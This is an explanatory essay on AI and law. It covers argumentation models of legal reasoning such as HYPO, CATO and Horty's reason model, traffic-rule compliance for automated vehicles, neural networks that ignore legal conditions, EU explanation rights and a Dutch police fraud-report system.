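- Legal terms have an open texture, meaning that nobody has fixed their boundaries in advance. It takes some stretching to call a sign on a tower "speech".
- A legal question can have more than one answer, but a court must still give a reasonable answer in time.
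- The answers can change. Verheij suspects that a court might now interpret freedom of speech even more broadly.

The alternative is to treat a decision as the construction of a theory. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, quote Thorne McCarty, who built one of the first programs for legal argument in the 1970s. He wrote that the important process in law is "not theory application, but theory construction". For the sign, the construction might go like this:

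1. The facts are that a sign stands on a tower. The rule is the landscape regulation, and the conclusion is that there was an offence.
2. The defence objects that the sign expresses a political opinion. The facts now include an act of speech, so the constitution becomes relevant.
3. The two rules conflict. The judges decide that the constitution prevails, and the conclusion changes to no offence.

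Programs can represent the third step well. The second step is much harder, because somebody has to recognize that the sign is speech before any rule about speech can apply. Much of the work on precedents is meant to help with this second step.

### Exceptions and priorities between rules

In the 1980s, researchers began to write statutes as logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can execute. The best-known example is a 1986 version of the British Nationality Act. For example, in a program for American trade secrets law, the plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. The information was a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. The defendant misappropriated it if he used it and did something wrong to get it, such as breaching a confidence.

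Exceptions need more care. Sartor, in *Argumentation in AI and law*, gives this rule:

Murder ← Intentional killing, not Justification

Here "not Justification" means that the program has failed to prove a justification. With classical deduction, a designer would have to write each new exception into every rule it affects. The program would gradually look less like the statute, so a lawyer would find it harder to check.

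According to Sartor, deductive systems have nevertheless succeeded in taxation and social security, where there are many rules and little controversy about them. One such system, SoftLaw, is a remote ancestor of a product that Oracle sells for building deductive systems.

Where two rules conflict and neither is written as an exception to the other, lawyers often use three principles:

- *Lex superior*: prefer the rule from the higher authority.
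- *Lex specialis*: prefer the more specific rule.
- *Lex posterior*: prefer the more recent rule.

The first principle fits the decision about the sign, because a constitution ranks above a provincial regulation. But the principles can disagree with each other, as they did in the procession example. In a model that Prakken and Sartor developed in the 1990s, a program can argue about priorities with the same kind of rules that it uses for everything else. Suppose a national statute allows posters on private buildings, and a newer town bylaw forbids them on historic ones. Somebody puts a poster on a historic private house. The program has four rules:

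- s: Private building ⇒ Poster allowed
- b: Historic building ⇒ Poster not allowed
- h: The statute comes from a higher authority ⇒ s has priority over b
- l: The bylaw is more recent ⇒ b has priority over s

The arguments from s and b attack each other, and so do the arguments from h and l. If the designer adds that h has priority over l, the program accepts that s has priority over b, and the poster may stay. The town could undercut the argument from h by replying that the statute lets towns protect historic buildings, which is a reason not to apply h here. The argument from l then stands, so b has priority over s and the owner must take the poster down.

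The lawyers in this dispute disagree about whether the statute gave the town this power, even if they agree about the posters. The program shows that the outcome depends on this question but cannot answer it by reading the statute.

### HYPO and the use of precedents

The logic program for trade secrets eventually asks its user whether the defendant breached a confidence. The statute's wording does not settle this, so lawyers look at how courts decided earlier cases. Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built a program called HYPO to argue from such cases.

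HYPO describes each case by up to thirteen "dimensions", aspects that can give one side a reason to win. Ten are either present or absent. Others have a range, such as security measures, which favour the plaintiff if they are strict and the defendant if there are none. The program treats the precedents that share the most dimensions with the new case as the most relevant.

The argument then has three stages, modelled on oral hearings in the US Supreme Court. One side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first side replies. *Computational Models of Legal Argument* reproduces HYPO's output for a 1979 dispute between two companies, USM and Marson Fastener:

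1. The defendant cites a case called Automated Systems. There, as here, the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders and to the defendant in negotiations, and the defendant won.
2. The plaintiff distinguishes that case, which means pointing out a difference that weakens the comparison. It took security measures, and the plaintiff in Automated Systems did not. It also cites a counterexample, Space Aero, in which a plaintiff who had taken security measures won despite disclosing the information in negotiations.
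3. The defendant distinguishes Space Aero. The present dispute concerns "vertical knowledge", a type of information that favours the defendant in HYPO, and Space Aero did not.

HYPO can also invent cases. Suppose the plaintiff has told seven outsiders its secret, and the defendant cites a precedent in which a plaintiff lost after telling 150. The plaintiff can ask the court to imagine that precedent with only 50 outsiders. If the earlier plaintiff should have won with 50, the current one should certainly win with seven. The program cannot determine whether a court would agree about the 50, but a lawyer preparing for trial would want an answer ready.

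### CATO's factors

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent. A factor is a type of fact that favours one side, such as the defendant knowing that the information was confidential.

Only some differences between two cases help the side that wants to avoid following a precedent. If the plaintiff won the earlier case, the defendant can point to a factor that helped the plaintiff there and is missing now, or to a new factor that favours the defendant. Pointing to an additional factor that favours the present plaintiff would not help the defendant.

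CATO can also argue about whether a difference matters. It groups factors under the broader concerns that they bear on, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent partly because the defendant had signed an agreement not to compete, and there is no such agreement in the new case. The plaintiff can play down the difference in two ways:

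- It can substitute another factor. If the new defendant knew that the information was confidential, this may do the same work as the missing agreement.
- It can cancel the missing factor. If the agreement in the precedent was not specific, it may have counted for little there.

If neither move is available, the defendant can emphasise the difference. These are recognisable lawyers' arguments, but their quality depends on how the designers grouped the factors. For example, a defendant might object that a person accepts a duty by signing a promise but not merely by knowing something. CATO could not represent that objection unless its designers had separated the two concerns.

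### When does a precedent bind a new case?

CATO and HYPO supply arguments and leave the user to choose between them. Sometimes there should be no choice, because the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. Sartor gives the standard test. Let P be the factors for the winner in the precedent and D the factors for the loser. Let P′ and D′ be the factors for the same two sides in the new case. The precedent binds if:

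P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D

In words, the new case has at least the same factors for the winner and at most the same factors against. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. Here is an invented precedent that the plaintiff won, with three later cases:

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Does the precedent bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Nondisclosure agreement; defendant knew of confidentiality | Disclosed in negotiations | |
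| Case A | Nondisclosure agreement; defendant knew of confidentiality; security measures | Disclosed in negotiations | Yes |
| Case B | Nondisclosure agreement; defendant knew of confidentiality | Disclosed in negotiations; disclosed to outsiders | No |
| Case C | Defendant knew of confidentiality | Disclosed in negotiations | No |

In Case A, the plaintiff has everything the earlier plaintiff had, plus security measures, and the defendant has nothing new, so a court that found for the defendant would contradict the precedent. In Case B, the defendant can distinguish the precedent because this plaintiff also told outsiders, which leaves the court free to decide either way. In Case C, the defendant can point to the missing agreement.

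Prakken and Sartor showed how to give such a precedent to a program that reasons with rules. The plaintiff's factors together form the condition of one defeasible rule, and the defendant's factors form the condition of another. The outcome supplies a priority between the two:

- r₁: Nondisclosure agreement, Knew of confidentiality ⇒ Plaintiff wins
- r₂: Disclosed in negotiations ⇒ Defendant wins
- r₁ has priority over r₂

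This approach assumes that adding a factor for one side never weakens that side. Prakken's jogging example is a problem for this assumption, because heat and rain each discourage jogging but together may encourage it. The usual answer is that a designer should choose different factors in such cases.

Comparing whole cases also makes it too easy to avoid a precedent. Suppose the parties disagree only about whether the defendant breached a confidence. The test above lets him distinguish the precedent by citing a new factor that bears only on whether the information was valuable. Prakken and Sartor therefore preferred to sort the factors by issue and derive rules for each issue. The precedent would then still settle the question of confidence, whatever the parties say about value.

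### Horty's reason model

The test so far uses only the outcome of the precedent. Horty's reason model also takes into account the reason the court gave for its decision. This reason is a set U of some or all of the factors that favour the winner. The precedent establishes that U outweighs D, the set of factors that favour the loser. A later court may decide for either side as long as its decision does not contradict the priorities that earlier decisions have established.

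Suppose the court in the invented precedent found for the plaintiff because the defendant knew that the information was confidential, without relying on the nondisclosure agreement. The court has then decided that knowledge outweighs disclosure in negotiations. Case C contains exactly these two factors, so the plaintiff must win even though there was no nondisclosure agreement.

Case B remains open, but the model limits the reasons the court can give. The court may find for the defendant because the plaintiff told outsiders, a factor the first court never weighed, but not merely because of the disclosure in negotiations, since that would rank this factor above knowledge. This seems closer to how courts treat each other's decisions than comparing outcomes alone does. However, somebody has to work out from the judgment which factors the court relied on, and judges do not always make this clear.

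### Foxes, ducks and fish

When no precedent binds, a court can still ask which values the earlier decisions protected. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner introduced this idea into AI and law with cases about hunted animals, three of which have become standard:

- In Pierson, the plaintiff was chasing a fox for sport on open land when the defendant killed it and took it. The defendant won.
- In Keeble, the plaintiff lured ducks to his own pond to sell them, and the defendant scared them away out of malice. The plaintiff won.
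- In Young, the plaintiff was closing his net around some fish at sea when the defendant, another fisherman, went in and caught them. The defendant won.

Suppose Young is still undecided. Neither precedent binds the court, because the fisherman was earning a living, unlike the fox hunter, but was not on his own land, unlike the pond owner.

Bench-Capon's analysis uses three values: legal certainty, protection of property and economic benefit. Certainty favours the defendant if the plaintiff has not caught the animal, because a clear test of possession avoids disputes. In Pierson, nothing weighed against certainty. In Keeble, property and economic benefit together outweighed it. In Young, the plaintiff had no property to protect, since he had not caught the fish and was not on his own land. Both men fished for a living, so economic benefit favoured neither, and the defendant should win on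 certainty alone.

That is the right outcome, but there is another way to reach it. *Before and after Dung* describes a Dung framework of 26 arguments from seven such cases. In that framework, Young depends on a cycle of four arguments about whether the defendant had competed unfairly. The court broke the cycle by holding that it should not rule on unfair competition.

The two reconstructions agree about Young but could differ on the next case. In Ghen v Rich, a dispute over a whale, the whalers had established conventions about what was fair. The framework contains an argument that the court should respect those conventions, and if that argument is accepted, the plaintiff wins, as he did in reality. None of the three values covers trade customs, so a designer would have to add a value or reinterpret an existing one. A model can thus match every past decision and still miss the reason for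 one of them, and the error may appear only when a new kind of case arises.

### Precedents that lose their force

Berman and Hafner also studied how a precedent can weaken over time. Their main example is a series of New York decisions about which state's or country's law to apply. Under the territorial rule, a court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under the centre-of-gravity rule, it applies the law of the place with the most important connections to the dispute.

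| Decision | Type of claim | Circumstances | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1938 | Tort | New Yorkers driving in Montana | Territorial |
| Kerfoot, 1945 | Tort | New Yorkers driving in Virginia | Territorial |
| Auten, 1954 | Contract | Child support, mainly connected with England | Centre of gravity |
| Kaufman, 1959 | Tort | Death of a climber in Oregon | Territorial |
| Haag, 1961 | Contract | Child support, mainly connected with Illinois | Centre of gravity |
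| Kilberg, 1961 | Tort | Flight from New York that crashed in Massachusetts | Exception to the territorial rule |
| Babcock, 1963 | Tort | New Yorkers driving in Ontario | Centre of gravity |

The choice of law could decide the dispute. Massachusetts limited damages for the air crash to $15,000, while New York had no limit. Ontario did not let an injured passenger sue the driver.

Verheij turns the seven decisions into a case model. He ranks the landmark decision in Babcock above the others, which he ranks equally. To see what the law was in a given year, he leaves out later decisions and asks what follows from the premise "tort". As in the driving examples, an argument is conclusive if every case that fits its premise implies its conclusion, and presumptively valid if at least one of the highest-ranked of those cases does.

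1. In 1938 the model contains only Smith. The territorial rule follows conclusively from "tort".
2. In 1959 there are three tort cases, and all of them apply the territorial rule. It still follows conclusively.
3. In 1961 Kilberg adds a tort case with an exception. The territorial rule no longer holds in every tort case, so it follows only presumptively. The exception follows presumptively too, because Kilberg ranks equally with the older cases.
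4. In 1963 Babcock outranks all the other tort cases. Only the centre-of-gravity rule now follows presumptively. The territorial rule no longer follows at all, although the cases that applied it are still in the model.

From 1954, the contract cases make the centre-of-gravity rule follow presumptively when the type of claim is unspecified, but not for torts. A lawyer in a tort case could therefore cite it as a rule the court had accepted elsewhere, nine years before Babcock.

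The model describes this history neatly but could not have predicted it. Its cases record which rule each court applied but omit most of the facts that led the court to apply it. Verheij also gave Babcock its high rank with hindsight. If Babcock had the same rank as the others, all three possibilities would follow presumptively in 1963, and the model would not show the turning point that lawyers saw.

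The court reasoned that Ontario's only link to the dispute was "the purely adventitious circumstance that the accident occurred there". To use this reason, a program would need information about where the driver and passenger lived, where the journey began and who insured the car. Verheij builds a second case model that links the territorial rule to predictability and the other rule to avoiding accidental results. But this model ranks all its cases equally, so it does not explain why the court came to care more about accidental results.

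### How well do the models reproduce real decisions?

The earliest systems, HYPO and the logic programs of the 1980s, were meant to help lawyers prepare cases rather than predict case outcomes. A lawyer preparing a case wants to see the other side's best arguments, and a judge will decide the verdict. *Before and after Dung* notes that researchers only used these techniques for prediction much later.

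The program AGATHA takes a set of decided cases, described by factors and values, and searches for a theory (a set of rules with priorities between them) that explains the decisions. Its search ranks theories higher if they explain more of the cases and are simpler. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon reported that its theories were better than those people had constructed by hand, and explained the cases about as well as IBP, the best method reported at the time. Unlike IBP, AGATHA can work without an expert first supplying the legal structure of the field. However, explaining past decisions is easier than predicting new ones, and people still had to describe every case in terms of factors.

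The ANGELIC method relies more on experts. An analyst breaks a legal question down into issues, the issues into more specific factors, and so on until the lowest items are questions a user can answer from the facts of a case. For the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, the issues include whether the tribunal was independent and whether it decided within a reasonable time. The analyst then writes a condition for each item that states when to accept it, based on the items directly below it. The result is an abstract dialectical framework, a generalisation of Dung's framework in which each item can have its own acceptance condition.

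This structure makes mistakes easier to find. If the program reaches the wrong outcome, the analyst can check each issue against the judgment, find the one the program decided wrongly and change its condition. If a court later changes its approach to delays, the analyst can revise the condition about reasonable time without changing the others.

Accuracy figures for programs of this type usually measure only the step from factors to outcome, because a person decides which factors are present in each test case. If that person has already read the outcome, it may influence their choices. For example, they may be more willing to record an "unreasonable delay" in a case that the applicant won. A stricter test would use new cases and ask lawyers to record the factors from the facts alone, before they saw the court's decision.

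### Open-textured terms and the cost of encoding law

Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor, in *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, point out that a case reaches a lawyer as a client's story, not as a set of facts. In their example, a man developed an innovative product at one company, and another company has offered him a job developing something similar. He wants to know whether he may accept. He does not say whether the information is a trade secret or whether he would breach a confidence, because that is what he is asking.

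A program can divide a legal question into smaller ones. For example, whether an employee would breach a confidence may depend on whether he signed an agreement and whether he knew that the information was confidential. These smaller questions are easier to answer, but they can still require judgment. If his manager once told him to be careful whom he talked to, someone has to decide whether that amounts to knowing. CABARET, a successor to HYPO, uses precedents to help settle whether a disputed term applies, while statutory rules determine the general structure of the argument. The user gets arguments about the term, but someone must first describe the precedents and the new case.

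Experts therefore have to encode the field of law once and keep it up to date, and somebody has to describe every new case. Both tasks can be worth the money in income tax, because the same rules apply to millions of people and the Dutch tax service already has most of the facts, such as salaries and mortgage interest, in its databases. It fills in much of the form before the taxpayer logs in. In a field with a few difficult disputes a year, a lawyer may finish the case sooner than an analyst could finish the model. Large government systems can also fail for reasons unrelated to legal reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence as Law* mentions a Dutch project to modernise the population registers, which are databases of names, addresses and marriages. The government abandoned it after spending 90 million euros.

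Learning from data can reduce the first part of the work. Split-Up, a 1990s system for Australian family law, used neural networks to learn how much weight to give the relevant factors, because judges in that field have wide discretion that no set of rules could capture. It then presented the result as a Toulmin diagram. This saves experts from inventing weights, but the program fits the argument to a conclusion the network has already reached, so refuting the argument would not change what the network had learned.

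Language models may reduce the work of identifying factors by reading the client's story and proposing which ones it contains. A lawyer would still need to check the proposals, especially for factors that nobody has thought to include. For example, a complete list of factors for landscape law would include the height, position and materials of the sign on the tower, but might not include what was written on it.

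## Can argumentation help automated decisions comply with the law?

HYPO and CATO help people argue about someone else's conduct, but a self-driving car or a program that scores loan applicants has to make lawful decisions itself. Its operator may also have to explain a decision, and the person affected may have a right to contest it. Meeting one of these requirements does not ensure meeting the others. A car can obey every traffic rule without giving anyone a reason for braking, and a bank can clearly explain an unlawful refusal, or explain a refusal and then ignore the applicant's reply.

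### Traffic rules for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have repeatedly failed to comply with traffic law on public roads. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions violations, suspended licences and fatal crashes. It notes that the legality of a left turn may depend on the signals, road markings and right-of-way rules together. Baidu's Apollo Go service in China had provided more than 20 million rides by February 2026, so even a low error rate could produce many mistakes.

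Defeasible logic suits traffic rules because many of them have exceptions. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, use a version called defeasible deontic logic, which can also express norms. Their notation marks an action as obligatory with [O], forbidden with [F] and permitted with [P]. Forbidding an action is the same as making it obligatory not to do it, and an action is permitted if there is no such obligation.

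Rule 140 of the Queensland road rules says that drivers must not overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The encoding has three parts:

- r140: ⇒ [F] Overtake
- r140exc: Clear view of approaching traffic, Can overtake safely ⇒ [P] Overtake
- r140exc has priority over r140

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. The second applies only if both of its conditions hold, and it then prevails. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry:

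| What the car has established | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear view and can overtake safely | r140 and r140exc | Permitted |
| A bend hides the approaching traffic | r140 | Forbidden |
| A sensor has failed, so it has no information about approaching traffic | r140 | Forbidden |

The last row shows why it matters which norm is the rule and which is the exception. If the designer had permitted overtaking by default and treated danger as the exception, a car with a broken sensor would be allowed to overtake.

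Expressing the rule in logic is easier than defining "clear view" and "safely" for a computer, since the rule gives no distances. For the overtaking rules, Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote 694 database queries that use methods from traffic research to calculate, for example, a safe distance between two vehicles. If the result is 10 metres, the program treats a gap of 11 metres as safe and a gap of 9 metres as unsafe, though a court might judge either gap differently.

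The program checks a manoeuvre every 0.05 seconds. In one simulated overtaking that lasted 11.1 seconds, the car complied at every moment but one. At 5.9 seconds it failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, so the program classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal. This result is useful to an engineer testing the car, but it doesn't determine what the car should do at 5.9 seconds. Rule 144 forbids a car to return to its lane until it is far enough past the vehicle it is overtaking, so pulling in at once may be illegal too. A separate planning program would have to find another option, such as braking and dropping back, which the logic could then check.

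To test the program, Bhuiyan and colleagues showed videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres to 32 licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors. Sixteen manoeuvres were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and 24 were close to a threshold. The drivers agreed with the program about 84 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 59 per cent in the borderline ones, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Bhuiyan and colleagues conclude that the borderline cases really were borderline. But the thresholds may also have been in the wrong place, and the results fit either explanation. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since some participants, including instructors, rejected a manoeuvre because the car overtook on the left, which can be lawful in Queensland. Traffic lawyers would have been a better comparison for the borderline cases.

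Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had a similar difficulty when they formalised part of the German road traffic act. A rule must mean the same in the car's software as in law, and they call this the congruence problem in a paper collected by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023) in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. Manufacturers cannot avoid it, because United Nations regulations require them to show that an automated system complies with local traffic rules.

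Local rules also differ, and some differences matter more than others. A British car must drive on the other side of the road in the United States, but its front and rear number plates already satisfy a rule that requires only a rear plate. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) represents such rules as an argumentation theory with four levels of priority, based on how strictly the law requires compliance. The designer can then weigh the cost of a change against the priority of the rule that requires it.

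A car may have to break a rule to drive safely. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke therefore include exceptions for critical manoeuvres. For example, a designer could add a rule that permits crossing a solid line to avoid a child, and give it priority over the rule that forbids crossing.

### How an accurate system can ignore the law

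Instead of writing rules, a developer could train a neural network on past decisions and count how often it is right. Bench-Capon's 1993 benefits experiment, in which networks with high overall scores misjudged how age counted, shows what this can miss. The benefit covered the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and an applicant had to meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
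- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the United Kingdom
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was only attending as an out-patient

Each application also contained 52 irrelevant items. The networks decided about 99 per cent of the test cases correctly, although they had misjudged the conditions on distance and age. This was possible because the ineligible applicants in Bench-Capon's generated data failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that missed one failure could usually reject them for another. Four of the six conditions were enough to decide 98.95 per cent of the cases.

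He then tested the networks on a set of applicants in which half were eligible and half failed exactly one of the six conditions, with the failures spread evenly among them. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83 per cent, so these networks must have made other mistakes. Training them on similar cases raised their accuracy to about 98 per cent, but age still began to count 15 years too early.

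One might suspect that the networks of 1993 were too primitive or had too little data. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. They also built special tests in which every applicant met all the conditions except possibly one, so that only this condition decided the outcome. These are the results for the simplest of their three networks:

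| Training cases | Ineligible applicants in training | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | Failed one or more conditions | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 | Failed one or more conditions | 99.8% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 | Failed exactly one condition | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 | Failed exactly one condition | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

With 2,400 ordinary training cases, the network did no better than chance on distance, even though it scored 99 per cent overall. Using twenty times as much data helped much less than choosing the data better. This would matter in a benefits office, because most applicants probably meet most of the conditions. An applicant who is a few years too young is much more typical than one who fails four conditions at once.

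Steging and colleagues found the same problem in Dutch tort law. Ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone has a duty to repair the damage, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on a sample of 500 cases, which covered about a third of them, were right in more than 98 per cent of ordinary test cases. But when the act was not imputable to the person, meaning that the law did not hold them responsible for it, the networks often predicted a duty anyway. Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5 per cent in such cases. Their accuracy figures imply a lower rate, roughly between half and three-quarters, but even that would make the network useless to someone whose defence is that the act was not imputable.

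Their method resembles unit testing, in which software developers test one component at a time. An expert can use explicit legal rules to generate the tests, so the rules still have a role when a network makes the decisions. But the expert must know which conditions to test, and a test for an open-textured condition such as "reasonable time" would itself be disputable.

Programs that use argumentation also need such tests. One that decides new cases by argumentation from past ones can cite a precedent for every decision and still treat the wrong similarities as relevant. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) used 2,000 applications for the same benefit to test such a program. It reported the program's accuracy but left a thorough evaluation of the program's reasons for later.

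### What people can demand under EU law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorises them. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

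A case brought by a customer in Austria, known as CK, tested what "meaningful information" means. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information. A second court, which had to enforce this ruling, did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

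The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must do this instead of disclosing the algorithm. A company that considers the information a trade secret must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

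The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision.

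The EU changed the timetable with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the system is part of a product. The current position is therefore as follows:

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
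|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Now |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Now |
| AI Act, requirements for high-risk systems | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight and instructions for interpreting the output | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Depends on the amended Article 113 |

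Anyone relying on Article 86 should check its date of application in Article 113. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some commentaries give August 2027, a date from before the Omnibus. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

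### Does the law require argumentation?

None of these provisions specifies a technique. A lender could comply with Articles 15 and 22 by using a simple points system, describing it in plain language and having a competent employee reconsider disputed refusals. Under the judgment in CK's case, the company has to describe the procedure it "actually applied", so it cannot let a neural network decide and then make up a plausible reason. A system that decides by evaluating arguments can meet this standard, since evaluating them is the procedure it applied, but so can a points system or a short list of rules.

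Researchers therefore have to show that argumentation works better than other methods. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) call argumentation "ideally suited" to contestable AI, which is a weaker claim than the "needs" in their title. They say a contestable system has to explain its decisions, exchange messages with the person who objects, and correct itself if the objection is sound. The person has to give grounds for the objection.

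Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. It refuses a woman who took parental leave. She can contest the decision in three ways:

- She can dispute the result, for example by arguing that she can afford the loan. She doesn't need an explanation for this.
- She can dispute the reasoning in her case, by arguing that parental leave should not count as a break in employment. She can do this only if she knows how the bank defined continuous employment.
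- She, or a regulator, can dispute the whole model because its definition is biased against parents.

Common explanation methods help less with the second objection. Some list the factors that counted most, so she would learn that career breaks mattered but not how they led to the refusal. She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have received the loan if she had taken no break, but this takes for granted that the bank was right to count the break against her.

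In ASPIC+, the bank could write its policy as defeasible rules, with c having priority over e:

- e: Employed ⇒ Continuously employed
- c: Career break ⇒ Not continuously employed

Suppose the bank lends to everyone whom the program accepts as continuously employed. At first the argument from c defeats the argument from e, and the bank refuses her the loan. If the bank accepts her objection, it adds a rule p, "Parental leave ⇒ Not c". The argument from p undercuts the argument from c, so the argument from e is accepted and she gets the loan. The new rule also applies to everyone else who took parental leave, whereas a bank employee who overrode the refusal would have helped only her.

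This is a good argument for the approach, because one person's successful objection also corrects decisions about others. But the program cannot determine whether the objection is sound, so someone needs the authority to accept or reject new rules. If that person works for the bank, applicants may need a way to appeal to someone outside it.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) compares explanations based on examples, rules and arguments, and similarly concludes that argumentation can best meet the legal requirements because law is defeasible, contestable and concerned with values. One of its examples is a driver fined for not stopping at a red light. A counterfactual explanation would be that stopping would have avoided the fine. But if he drove on to let an ambulance pass, he needs to know whether the law recognises an exception and, if so,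 why it did not apply, which an argument and its counterarguments can show.

Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm to select families for fraud checks. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities wrongly demanded money back from many families. A list of reasons that included nationality would have given those families something to challenge, but it would have helped them only if an official had been willing to listen, which no form of explanation can guarantee. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real judicial settings as future work.

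### Fraud reports at the Dutch police

The Dutch police have used argumentation to handle reports of online trade fraud, for example from people who paid a web shop and received nothing. They receive about 60,000 of these reports a year, and staff used to check each one by hand. Many of the cases are not crimes. For example, the seller may have sent the wrong product by mistake. Bex (2024), in *AI, Law and beyond*, describes a system that asks the complainant questions and then recommends whether to file an official report.

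The legal part of the system is an ASPIC+ model of the fraud article in the Dutch Criminal Code and the police's own policy rules. In simplified form, its rules are roughly these:

- f: Paid, Not sent, Deception ⇒ Fraud
- n: Not delivered, Waited ⇒ Not sent
- l: False location ⇒ Deception
- w: False website ⇒ Deception
- d: Delivery failure ⇒ Not n

The complainant fills in a form and describes what happened in their own words. The system has to find the relevant facts in this text. Bex and his colleagues tried machine learning and got acceptable results, but the final version mainly uses regular expressions, search patterns for particular wordings.

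Suppose a man writes that he paid, that nothing arrived and that the seller gave a false location. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It finds three facts: "Paid", "Not delivered" and "False location". Rule l gives it an argument for deception, but it cannot yet conclude that the seller didn't send the product, so it has no argument for fraud.
2. It looks for missing facts that could change this. Asking about a false website is pointless, because it already has an argument for deception. A delivery failure is also irrelevant for now, because there is no argument from rule n to undercut.
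3. It asks whether he waited long enough for the parcel. If he did not, nothing else he says can lead to the conclusion of fraud, so the system stops and recommends not filing a report. It can explain that the condition about waiting is missing.
4. If he did wait, rules n and f give an argument for fraud. A delivery failure would now undercut this argument, so that question has become relevant.

Choosing the questions this way spares complainants a long form, but it takes a lot of computation. Twenty open yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. A standard algorithm took several minutes to find the relevant questions. The researchers developed an approximate method that is almost instantaneous, according to Bex in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*.

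The police introduced the system in 2018, and it was still in use when Bex published his account in 2024. It reduced the time per complaint from about two hours to 15 minutes, and users rated it above 4 out of 5. Its recommendations matched those of police case workers in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to all 60,000 reports, the system and the case workers would disagree on 6,000 to 12,000 a year. The comparison does not show which side was right, since nobody checked the recommendations against court decisions.

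### Do explanations make people trust the system?

Bex and colleagues from public management studies tested the explanations in an experiment with more than 1,700 people. The system told all of them that their case was probably not fraud and advised them not to file a report. Between 40 and 60 per cent of those who received no explanation said they would file a report anyway, compared with between 20 and 35 per cent of those who received an explanation. Bex concludes that explanations increase citizens' trust.

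Real complainants were harder to persuade. In the police's internal evaluation, about 60 per cent of those advised not to file a report filed one anyway, even with an explanation. Bex mentions some evidence that they were angrier than the participants in the experiment because they had lost real money and wanted the police to get it back. Responses to imagined cases may therefore be a poor guide to how people will react to a real automated decision.

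Professionals reacted differently again. The system also showed case workers its recommendations, but without the explanations. They ignored the recommendations but valued the complete and well-organised files. Bex found much the same at a Dutch court, where paralegals tested a program that helped them prepare appeals against traffic fines. They liked the summaries and the search for similar cases, but found the predicted outcomes useless without reasons. However, explanations made little difference to police dispatchers who received predictions of a suspect's escape route. The dispatchers followed a prediction only when it agreed with their own intuition.

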